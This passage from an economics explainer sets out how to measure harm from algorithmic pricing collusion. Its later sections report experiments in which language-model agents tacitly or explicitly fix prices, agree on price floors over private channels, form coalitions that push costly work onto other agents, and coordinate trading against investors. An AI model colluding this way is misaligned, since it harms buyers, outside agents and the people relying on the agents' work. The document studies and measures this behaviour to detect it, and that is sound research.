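harm = [0.263 × (1 − δ^T) − 0.196 × δ^T] ÷ (1 − δ).

Buyers' total discounted gain is zero when δ^T is 0.573, which at δ = 0.95 means entry takes about 10.9 rounds. If entry takes 5 rounds, buyers gain 1.84 in total, and if it takes 20, they lose 1.97. Measuring a single round would give a loss of 0.263 or a gain of 0.196, depending only on whether the round came before or after entry.

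About half of the gain after entry comes from variety. If a third product appeared and prices stayed at 1.473, consumer surplus would rise by 0.097. The fall in price to 1.370 adds another 0.099. Logit demand assumes that every new product suits some buyers better than the existing ones, which is doubtful if the newcomer sells a near copy. If only the price cut counted, entry would have to come within about 6 rounds for buyers to gain overall.

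The assumption that the agents' high prices attract the third seller is harder to defend. That seller cares about what it will earn after it enters. If it expects the agents to start competing as soon as it does, it expects to earn 0.120 per round whether they were charging 1.766 or 1.473 beforehand, so their earlier profits give it no reason to enter.

Suppose entry has a one-time cost of 3. Competing forever is worth only 0.120 ÷ 0.05, or 2.40, so a seller that expects competition stays out. But if the agents held their price at 1.766 for a while, the newcomer could charge about 1.525 and earn 0.275 per round. Five rounds of this would be enough to cover its costs. Buyers would still be slightly worse off than in the benchmark during those five rounds, so entry would have to come within 8 rounds instead of 11. If the agents start competing sooner, the newcomer doesn't recover its costs,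 but buyers benefit from its entry.

The third seller's entry looks less favorable when measured by total surplus. It adds 0.111 per round, worth 2.21 at the time of entry, which is less than the 3 the seller spent. Buyers gain, but society as a whole would have been better off if the seller had not entered.

### If cooperation survives entry or prevents it

The agents may also keep cooperating and include the newcomer. Calvano and colleagues found a profit-gain index of 64 per cent with three sellers, which corresponds to a common price of about 1.66. Consumer surplus at that price is 0.633, so buyers remain worse off than with two competing sellers, and early entry can't turn the total into a gain.

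Cooperation could also keep the third seller out. Suppose entry costs only 2, so a third seller would enter even if it expected competition. If the agents would respond to any newcomer by pricing at cost, the third seller could earn only 0.039 per round and would stay out. The benchmark path then includes an entrant that the observed path lacks.

The table shows each case with δ = 0.95 and entry after 10 rounds. In the last row, the entrant appears only in the benchmark.

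| What happens after 10 rounds | Consumer surplus from then on | Harm per round from then on | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | 0.452 | 0.263 | 5.26 |
| A third seller enters and all three compete | 0.911 | −0.196 | −0.24 |
| A third seller enters and all three charge 1.66 | 0.633 | 0.082 | 3.10 |
| A third seller enters and all three charge 1.766 | 0.539 | 0.176 | 4.22 |
| The agents keep out a seller that would have entered | 0.452 | 0.459 | 7.61 |

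Simulations suggest that cooperation often weakens after entry but doesn't disappear. In one experiment by Calvano and colleagues, an extra seller entered and left at random, staying for 1,000 or 10,000 rounds on average. The profit-gain index fell below 60 per cent, and punishments became mild enough that cutting prices was often profitable, but prices were still far from competitive. This experiment is better evidence about entry than the three-seller one, where all the programs learned together from the start. But because entry was random, it doesn't test whether high profits attract entrants.

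Even without entry, the benchmark price may not stay competitive. Wiseman's *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?* studies firms that can go bankrupt during a price war. Under some conditions, including no entry, patient firms fight until at most one remains. Suppose the two sellers in the running market would have done this, pricing at cost until one failed and the other charged the single-seller price of 1.802. Cooperation at 1.766 costs buyers 0.724 for each round the war would have lasted, but after that it leaves them 0.161 per round better off than a single seller would. If the war would have lasted three rounds or fewer, cooperation benefits buyers overall. Wiseman also finds that the possibility of entry can make collusion easier, so an analyst can't assume that possible entry protects buyers.

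### Collusion that brings more and better products

Fershtman and Pakes (2000), in *A Dynamic Oligopoly with Collusion and Price Wars*, gave the best-known argument that buyers can gain from collusion in the long run. Firms in their model differ from each other, invest, enter and exit. Fershtman and Pakes solved the model numerically for an industry that could collude and for one that couldn't, perhaps because of an active antitrust authority. The collusive industry often charged higher prices, but it offered more and higher-quality products, and consumer surplus was larger.

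Only the collusive industry had price wars. In the working paper, Fershtman and Pakes (1999) explain that collusion is hard to sustain when a firm falls behind its competitors or a low-quality firm enters. The weak firm is likely to leave soon, so its rivals have a reason to drive it out by cutting prices. An analyst who sampled prices during such a war might conclude that the industry was competitive, although the war happened only because the firms could collude.

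Abbring, Campbell and Yang (2010), in *Simple Markov-Perfect Industry Dynamics*, reproduced the gain to consumers in a simpler model, which makes the mechanism easier to see. The market has room for at most two firms. Each pays 470 to enter and 20 per period to stay, and must complete several stages of development before its product is ready, with an even chance of completing a stage in each period. A parameter λ sets how much the firms collude once they are selling, from 0 (no collusion) to 1 (behaving like two branches of a monopoly). For each of 101 values of λ, they ran 10,000 simulations of 100 periods each, with a discount factor of 0.95.

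When λ is low, a second firm can't recover its entry cost even at peak demand, so the market without collusion is often a monopoly and buyers pay the monopoly price anyway. As λ rises, entry becomes more attractive, until two firms enter immediately and consumer surplus jumps. The product arrives sooner because two firms are trying to develop it, and buyers more often pay a duopoly price, which is below the monopoly price unless collusion is complete. Beyond that point, more collusion mainly raises prices, and consumer surplus gradually falls. But it is still higher at full collusion than at none, because buyers get the product earlier.

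The firms' combined profit is lower under full collusion than under none, since two firms often pay fixed costs where one would have been enough. Total surplus is lower too. With these numbers, full collusion benefits outsiders and hurts the firms as a group, the opposite of what comparing prices in a fixed market would show.

Both models depend on firms colluding on price but not on investment. Fershtman and Muller (1986), in *Capital investments and price agreements in semicollusive markets*, call a market semicollusive when firms compete on long-term choices, such as capacity, and collude on ones they can change quickly, such as price. If the firms also agreed to develop fewer products, the gain to buyers could disappear. So the argument is a poor defence for agents that control research budgets or stock levels as well as prices.

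It is also unclear how common the right conditions are. The simpler model produces its large jump in a market so small that competition can't support a second firm. In the running market, two sellers already earn 0.223 each at the one-shot Nash price, so there may be no missing product for collusive profits to fund. Abbring and colleagues note that Fershtman and Pakes's model is so complex that it is very hard to repeat the analysis with other parameter values. Their own model can be solved quickly for many values, but it treats the amount of collusion as given and leaves out firms' investment choices.

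The result also depends on when the comparison removes collusion. If it removes collusion from the beginning, the second product may never exist. If it removes collusion after both products are on sale, buyers immediately get lower prices and keep both products, at least until a firm leaves. Collusion may therefore have helped past buyers in an industry where ending it now would help current ones. Even where collusion paid for a useful product, a public grant might have paid for it without raising prices.

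### Harm that arrives after years of learning

Programs in the running market reached the price of 1.766 after a long period of learning. In one setting that Calvano and colleagues tried, learning took 850,000 rounds on average, which is 97 years if prices change hourly, 24 years if they change every 15 minutes, and about 19 months if they change every minute. With hourly changes and an annual discount factor of 0.95, a loss that begins after 97 years counts for less than 1 per cent of the same loss beginning today. The market would probably have changed a great deal by then, so the programs might never reach the final price.

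Buyers can also lose while the programs are learning. If both programs start by choosing at random from the 15 prices, consumer surplus initially averages about 0.535 per round, which is 0.18 less than at the one-shot Nash price.

If the comparison removes the agents, all of this loss from their experiments belongs in the total. If it removes only their cooperation, the better comparison is the moving benchmark that Calvano and colleagues use for profits, which still includes the experiments. Even measured against that benchmark, their programs' profits began to rise long before learning was complete, so harm from cooperation begins before the final round.

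Newer programs learn faster. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* tested soft actor-critic, a method that uses neural networks, in the running market. Unlike Q-learning, this method also uses each result to revise its estimates for nearby prices. Prices first fell towards the Nash level and then rose, reaching high levels within about 50,000 rounds, or a little under six years if prices change hourly.

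Their final prices were lower than those of the Q-learning programs. The profit-gain index averaged about 30 per cent across 100 runs and ranged from 10 to 60 per cent, while random pricing would have scored 40 per cent. When the researchers forced one program to undercut the other for a round, the cut was unprofitable in only 36 per cent of tests. In the other tests the gain from undercutting was usually tiny, so the programs had little reason to change. But the high prices didn't always depend on punishment.

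An index of 30 per cent corresponds to a common price of about 1.56 and a loss to buyers of 0.08 per round, less than a third of the loss at 1.766. But the faster programs do more harm when later losses are discounted. If prices change hourly, the annual discount factor is 0.95, and buyers lose nothing until learning is complete, the discounted harm from the faster programs is about 30 times as large. In the same study, another method raised the index above 80 per cent in about 5,000 rounds, or seven months of hourly price changes, by charging high prices whatever its rival did. A rival could exploit such a program, but buyers lose just as much for as long as it remains in use.

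### Training before deployment

Firms can avoid much of this delay by training programs in a simulator. But a program learns to cooperate with the partner it trained with. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the profit-gain index fell from 85 per cent to about 20. It then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time, though even that could take years if prices are set hourly. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude from their own re-pairing test that programs carry none of their learned coordination to new partners.

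*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) studies what happens if firms choose their trained programs with such encounters in mind. Each firm picks a type of program, such as a cooperative one that is easy to exploit or a cooperative one that is hard to exploit, and decides how quickly it should adapt. The programs then play 10,000 rounds, or about three months if prices change every 15 minutes. Luo and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibria of this choice.

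With equal costs of 1, they found one such equilibrium with a profit-gain index of about 70 per cent and another with about 50 per cent. In the running example, buyers would lose roughly 0.20 and 0.14 per round at these levels. Programs that had trained together exceeded 80 per cent with little or no adaptation. Pretraining can therefore shorten the time before serious harm occurs from decades to months.

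Cooperation didn't last when one firm's cost was 1 and the other's 0.8, because the lower-cost firm did better by choosing a program that competed. Calvano and colleagues had found an index of 76 per cent with an even larger difference in costs, but their programs had identical settings that neither firm chose strategically. Cooperation was also weaker when the programs started with pessimistic estimates of future profit. Luo and colleagues assume that firms know each other's costs and that training is free, so their results are better evidence that rapid cooperation is possible than of how often it would happen.

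An analyst also has to decide whether the benchmark should keep the programs' training as it was. If a vendor trained two clients' programs together, and that joint training is the conduct in question, the benchmark should use programs trained separately.

### Booms and slumps

When demand changes, the period sampled can determine the result. For example, landlords who used pricing software charged lower rents than other landlords in the recession of 2009 but higher rents in 2015.

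The same can happen in the running market even if the agents cooperate fully throughout. Suppose the quality parameter a, which sets how much buyers will pay, is 1.5 in a slump and 2.5 in a boom. Human managers would have charged 1.65 in both states. The agents charge the monopoly price for each.

| Period | Agents' price | One-shot Nash price | Harm relative to the managers | Harm relative to one-shot Nash |
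|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slump | 1.59 | 1.40 | −0.031 | 0.129 |
| Boom | 2.31 | 1.50 | 0.613 | 0.766 |
| Equal time in each | – | – | 0.291 | 0.447 |

A study that compares the agents with the managers during a slump will find that the agents help buyers. Over a longer period, they do so only if slumps take up more than 95 per cent of the time. Relative to the one-shot Nash price, buyers lose in both slumps and booms, but they lose six times as much in booms.

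Real agents may be unable to keep prices at the monopoly level in a boom, because undercutting brings the largest immediate gain when demand is high. The pattern also requires changes in demand that last long enough for sellers to notice. Calvano and colleagues tested shocks that lasted one round and that the programs couldn't observe before setting prices. The profit-gain index fell from 85 per cent to 80 per cent with small shocks and 70 per cent with larger ones. Averaging over many rounds solves the sampling problem for such short shocks, but a recession can last longer than the whole data set.

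### Choosing the horizon, the discount rate and what may vary

1. **Set the start and end dates.** Both paths should start when the conduct began, and the comparison should continue until they meet again. That may be well after cooperation ends, since former cartel members can have reasons to keep prices high. If the paths never meet, the analyst can stop when later rounds carry little weight. At δ = 0.95, the first 90 rounds carry 99 per cent of it. Stopping much earlier can change the sign. With entry after 5 rounds, the running example shows a loss of 0.50 over 10 rounds but a gain of 1.84 over all rounds.

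2. **Choose the discount rate in calendar time.** The analyst should choose a yearly rate and then convert it to the length of a round. Copying δ from a pricing program can give absurd results. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* calculates that a factor of 0.99 per half-hour makes profit a year away worth about 10^−77 of profit today. The analyst should also try other reasonable rates. In the entry example, the latest date at which entry still compensates buyers is about 5 rounds at δ = 0.90 and 28 rounds at δ = 0.98.

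3. **Decide what may differ between the paths.** Wars, recessions and changes in wholesale costs should normally be the same on both. Entry, investment and product quality may differ if there is evidence that the conduct affected them, such as a rival's business plan that cites current prices. It is tempting to let everything vary, but *Lessons From Empirical Work on Market Dynamics* warns that dynamic models became very complex when researchers applied them to actual market institutions. A simpler model may be good enough. Salz and Vespa (2019), in *Estimating Dynamic Games of Oligopolistic Competition*, had people play an entry-and-exit game in a laboratory and used a Markov perfect model to predict their behavior under changed conditions. Collusion among the players made the predictions wrong, but in most cases only modestly.

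4. **Cover complete cycles.** The data should include both strong and weak demand, and whole price cycles where prices move in cycles. If they cover only a slump, the analyst should limit the finding to slumps or use a model to estimate what would happen in a boom.

5. **Report who gains and loses at each date.** A discounted total can offset one person's loss with another's gain. In the entry example, people who bought only in the first 10 rounds paid 1.766 and never benefited from the third seller. The total may be the right figure for deciding on a policy, but not for calculating those buyers' damages.

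## Language-model agents, trading and tasks without prices

Trial-and-error pricing programs may need years to reach high prices, but some language models reach them within a few dozen rounds. Language models can also trade and divide up work. Equilibrium prices can serve as benchmarks for trading, but many shared tasks have no prices.

### Two language models in the running market

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two copies of GPT-4 in the running market, scaled up to 100 potential buyers. They prompted each agent to maximise long-run profit and gave it the unit cost, the last 100 rounds of results and its own notes from the previous round. The agents couldn't communicate and didn't know the demand formula. Each run lasted 300 rounds, and the results are averages over the last 50.

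The benchmarks are the one-shot Nash price of 1.473 and the joint monopoly price of 1.925. Fish and colleagues tried two prompts, neither of which suggested cooperating, and prices settled above the Nash level with both. The agents earned close to the monopoly profit when the prompt stressed profit. The average price was 1.69 with the other prompt, which mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales.

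In 2026 they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the prompt that stressed profit. The average price was 1.79, and each seller earned an average of 27.2 per round. If every seller had always charged 1.79, each would have earned 32.5, so prices must have varied a good deal. The actual earnings give a profit-gain index of 0.43, whereas a uniform price of 1.79 would give 0.89. At that uniform price, each buyer would have lost 0.283 compared with the Nash price. Buyers' actual average loss was smaller, because they gain more from a price below the average than they lose from one equally far above it.

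Fish and colleagues also reset some of the GPT-4 runs partway through and replaced one agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices than it had in the original run. This but-for world differs from the original run only in the notes, and researchers could not set up such a comparison in a real market.

In a separate experiment, pairs of agents bid for an item that both valued equally. The outsider was the auctioneer. In the one-shot Nash equilibrium, both bid the item's full value. With one prompt, each bidder kept an average of 11.5 per cent of that value, so the auctioneer lost about 23 per cent compared with the equilibrium. Total surplus didn't change because one of the bidders always got the item.

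### Four sellers and four models

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, extended the market to four sellers and used models from four providers. Lee ran each of eleven model combinations 20 times, with 200 rounds per run. The benchmarks are again the one-shot Nash and monopoly outcomes, here with prices of 1.33 and 2.05. The table gives averages over the last 50 rounds, with harm measured from the Nash price.

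| Models in the market | Profit-gain index | Price | Consumer surplus | Harm to buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini only | 0.72 | 2.29 | 0.235 | 0.785 |
| Claude only | 0.79 | 1.91 | 0.499 | 0.521 |
| DeepSeek only | 0.24 | 1.51 | 0.861 | 0.159 |
| GPT only | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0.290 | 0.730 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 0.353 | 0.667 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 0.573 | 0.447 |
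| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 0.813 | 0.207 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 0.458 | 0.562 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 0.918 | 0.102 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 0.963 | 0.057 |
| All four | 0.02 | 1.41 | 0.978 | 0.042 |

As with any comparison of agent designs, a different fixed benchmark would not change the ranking by harm to buyers, but it could change whether buyers are counted as losing or gaining. Compared with monopoly, buyers lose in three markets (Gemini, GPT, and Gemini with Claude) and gain in the other eight.

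The ranking depends on whose welfare counts. Among the single-model markets, Claude looks worst by sellers' profit, Gemini by consumer surplus and GPT by total surplus. The GPT agents scored below zero on profit because their prices usually drifted so far above the monopoly level that most buyers left. An authority that screened markets by profit alone would have classed the GPT market as competitive. With 20 runs per market, some of these differences are uncertain. Buyers clearly did worse with Gemini than with Claude, but the error range for GPT overlaps with both.

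The ranking can also change if the benchmark varies from market to market. The market with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers could be compared with either single-model market. Its buyers are 0.288 worse off than buyers in the DeepSeek-only market and 0.338 better off than those in the Gemini-only market. In the mixed market, the Gemini agents charged slightly more than the DeepSeek agents but earned less, so an agent's profit is a poor guide to how much it contributed to raising prices.

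Lee used each provider's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible, so the ranking says little about their stronger models.

### When agents agree on a price floor

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with three to eight agents that all had the same wholesale cost. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board.

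The agreements are much clearer evidence of cooperation than high prices alone. But Anthropic doesn't give a benchmark price or the demand, both of which are needed to calculate what buyers lost. The one-shot Nash price would be at or just above the wholesale cost if the goods were identical, but it could be much higher if each agent had its own niche. Matching prices aren't conclusive either, since competing sellers of identical goods would also match each other.

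Comparing prices with and without the private channel would not be enough either. That comparison measures the effect of the channel, and Anthropic reports that the agents colluded even without one. If prices were equally high in both cases, the channel would have done no harm, even though the cooperation might have done a lot.

### Traders with private information

In financial markets, the outsiders are other traders and anyone who relies on market prices for information. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies speculators who know what an asset is worth and use Q-learning to decide how much to trade. It builds on Albert Kyle's 1985 model, in which noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, and a market maker sets the price after seeing only the total of all orders. If speculators trade heavily on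 what they know, their orders move the price towards the true value and reduce their own profit, so they can earn more together if each trades less.

The basic Kyle model with two speculators gives three possible benchmarks. Suppose the asset's value and the noise traders' orders each have mean 0 and variance 1, and the market maker breaks even.

| Outcome | Each speculator's order when the asset is worth 1 | Noise traders' average loss | Share of the variation in value that the price reveals |
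|---|---|---|---|
| Non-collusive equilibrium | 0.71 | 0.471 | 67% |
| Cartel | 0.50 | 0.500 | 50% |
| Fully informative price | – | 0 | 100% |

A cartel costs noise traders 0.029 relative to the non-collusive equilibrium and 0.500 relative to a fully informative price. The second figure counts all the speculators' ordinary trading profits as harm, because nobody could profit from private information if the price already revealed it. The cartel may have a larger effect on people who don't trade at all, such as a manager who uses the share price to judge an investment, because it reduces the share of the variation in value that the price reveals from two-thirds to half.

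Who loses also depends on whether the market maker notices the collusion. If it keeps pricing as though the speculators were competing, the cartel earns 0.530 and noise traders lose 0.471, as before. The market maker loses the difference, 0.059.

Dou and colleagues add investors who buy less as the asset's price rises and don't use information about its value. In their simulations, the Q-learning speculators earned more than in the non-collusive equilibrium. Prices became less informative and the market became less liquid, meaning orders moved the price more.

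The programs earned the extra profits in two ways. When there was little noise trading and the uninformed investors had a strong influence on the price, the programs learned to trade cautiously and to punish each other with heavy trading if the price strayed too far. In other conditions, the extra profits came from a learning error. Heavy trading produces erratic profits, and a program that lost money on it through bad luck often stopped trying it and never learned that it was profitable on average.

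Profits can exceed the non-collusive benchmark because of collusion sustained by punishment or because of a learning error. Comparing profits with the benchmark can't distinguish the two, but changing the conditions can. Programs that give more weight to future profits earn more if punishment sustains cooperation, but hardly any more if the cause is a learning error. Reducing the noise strengthens collusion based on punishment and weakens the effect of learning errors.

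Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling behavior "collusion" when there is no agreement or intent. The objection is strongest for the learning error, which involves no coordination between the programs. As with pricing, though, outsiders lose the same amount whatever the behavior is called.

Outsiders may also react to what the agents do. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026), newer research finds that AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy when prices rise. Without the manipulation, these investors would have seen different prices and placed different orders, so an analyst would have to recalculate both the prices and their trades.

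### Market makers that learn their prices

A market maker that sells to better-informed clients has to charge more than an asset's average value to break even. Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth 90 or 110, and the client knows which. Her private reasons for wanting or not wanting the share add anything from −25 to 25 to its value to her, with every amount equally likely. At a price of 105, she buys 60 per cent of the time if the share is worth 110 and 20 per cent of the time if it is worth 90. The shares the market maker sells are therefore worth 105 on average, so it breaks even. Economists call this break-even price the Glosten-Milgrom price.

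If two market makers charge 108 instead, the client's average surplus per request falls from 5.00 to 3.89, a harm of 1.11. The harm would be 3.36 if the benchmark were a price of 100, the share's average value. But a market maker that charged 100 would lose 2 per request and soon stop trading.

Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, had Q-learning market makers set prices for a million clients in each of 1,000 simulations. The programs learned to allow for better-informed clients, but they still charged more than the Glosten-Milgrom price. Colliard and colleagues designed the experiment to rule out tacit collusion. They attribute the markup to noisy results, because undercutting a rival is profitable on average but can lose money with any particular client. As the programs experimented less, they stopped learning that undercutting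 was profitable. None of the clients' loss relative to the Glosten-Milgrom price therefore comes from cooperation.

Comparing raw prices would also have given the wrong ranking. All else equal, the gap between the price and the share's average value was wider when clients had private information, but the markup over the Glosten-Milgrom price was smaller.

### Dividing up work

When a team of agents shares out tasks, there may be no price to compare. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, instead measure how far the team falls short of the best result it could have achieved together:

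joint regret = score of the best joint choice − score of the observed choice.

This formula lets every agent's choice change, unlike an individual regret test. In one task, agents that represent software engineers choose which work tickets to take. The team gains points for each claim and for high-priority tickets. It loses points for duplicate claims and for the work itself, with a larger deduction when an agent lacks the right skills or enough time.

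A small version has three agents and three tickets of equal priority. Each claim earns the team 10 points, and each duplicate claim loses it 10. The cost of the work is as follows.

| Agent | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 8 |

Each agent can claim one ticket or none, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible joint choices, few enough to check them all. In the best one, A takes ticket 3, B takes ticket 2 and C takes ticket 1, for a total cost of 6 and a score of 30 − 6 = 24. If A and B privately agree to take the two easy tickets, leaving C with ticket 3, the total cost rises to 10 and the score falls to 20, so joint regret is 4.

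Besides the best joint result, the benchmark could be the result the same agents reach without a private channel. Suppose they then find the best assignment half the time, and A and C both claim ticket 1 the other half. The best assignment scores 24 and a clash scores 30 − 4 − 10 = 16, so the average is 20. A third possible benchmark is the result when the agents run independently, with no communication at all. Each then claims its own cheapest ticket, and A and C always clash.

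| Benchmark | Team's score | Team's loss when A and B collude | Extra cost to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best joint result | 24 | 4 | 6 |
| Same agents, no private channel | 20 | 0 | 6 |
| Independently run agents | 16 | −4 | 6 |

Depending on the benchmark, collusion between A and B hurts the team, helps it or makes no difference, but C's work costs 8 instead of 2 in every case. The team's score measures how much collusion harms whoever wants the work done, but C's loss needs a separate measure.

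Nakamura and colleagues use a measure they call coalition advantage. They calculate each agent's individual regret, then subtract the colluders' average from the other agents' average. In the example, A and B already have their cheapest tickets, so their regret is zero. C would have saved 6 with ticket 1, so the advantage is 6. This assumes that the penalty for a duplicate claim falls on the team. If C bore the penalty itself, it would gain nothing by switching to ticket 1, so C's regret would be zero and the measure would miss its loss.

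Their simulated hospital shows why a measure like this is necessary. Some colluding groups included the agent that controlled shared supplies and were instructed to benefit themselves without reducing the overall score. Teams with these groups had about the same joint regret as ordinary teams, but the colluders usually gained an advantage.

Comparing cooperating agents with independent ones is fair only if both have the same job and budget. Anthropic had 45 agents with a shared forum look for security flaws in software, and they found 266 while processing 27 million tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. Independent agents found 21 with 6.5 million tokens. The group found about 10 flaws per million tokens, and the independent agents found about 3. But the independent agents were restricted to the core code, and about half of the group's finds were outside it.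 Within the core code, the group found about 5 per million tokens, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable there.

### Telling incompetence from collusion

A large joint regret doesn't prove collusion. In the example, an accidental clash between A and C produces a joint regret of 8, twice the regret from the deal between A and B. Anthropic reports an extreme case in which agents fell far short of the best joint result without colluding. The agents shared a job queue and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded the system with automatic requests, and in one run it accepted only 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests.

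Pricing agents can fail in a similar way. In 4 of Lee's 20 Gemini runs, all the sellers kept their price at 3.00, where they had set it in the first round. In their notes, they described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. But each earned only 0.034 per round, less than half of the one-shot Nash profit, and could have earned about 0.54 by cutting its price to 1.79 while the others stayed at 3.00. Even a cartel maximizing joint profit would have charged less. Buyers lost almost all of their surplus.

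One safeguard is to test each agent alone, because if a model can't find the most profitable price without a rival, its high prices in competition may be mistakes. Before their main experiment, Fish and colleagues asked five models to set prices as the only seller. Only GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all three of its runs.

A control group is more direct. Nakamura and colleagues gave 19 models the same tasks with and without a private channel between two randomly chosen agents. The prompts didn't mention collusion, and both versions used the same ten random seeds, which fix details such as the tasks and the order in which agents act. Subtracting one result from the other therefore removes the effect of any incompetence that affects both versions equally.

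The agents' conversations looked more collusive with the private channel. Another language model rated the conversations from 0 to 5, and the average rating rose by 0.51 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). But the average coalition advantage rose by 0.31 (interval −0.52 to 1.19), so there is no clear evidence that the pair gained anything. The advantage rose for 11 of the 19 models, about as many as expected by chance. When the prompt told the pair to maximise their joint reward, it rose for 15.

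Nakamura and colleagues then ran GPT-4.1 mini with 50 seeds and found an increase of 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. They had chosen this model because its first result was high, so the finding needs a fresh test.

A private channel lets two agents exchange more messages and keep them secret, so any difference in results from the control group could come from either. Giving the control group an extra public channel of the same size would separate the two effects.

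Incompetence can also hide an attempt to collude. In the ticket task, two agents running the model Kimi K2 had instructions to collude but gained little, even when they chose first and could have taken better tickets. The measured harm to the other agents was small, but a more capable model with the same instructions might do much more.
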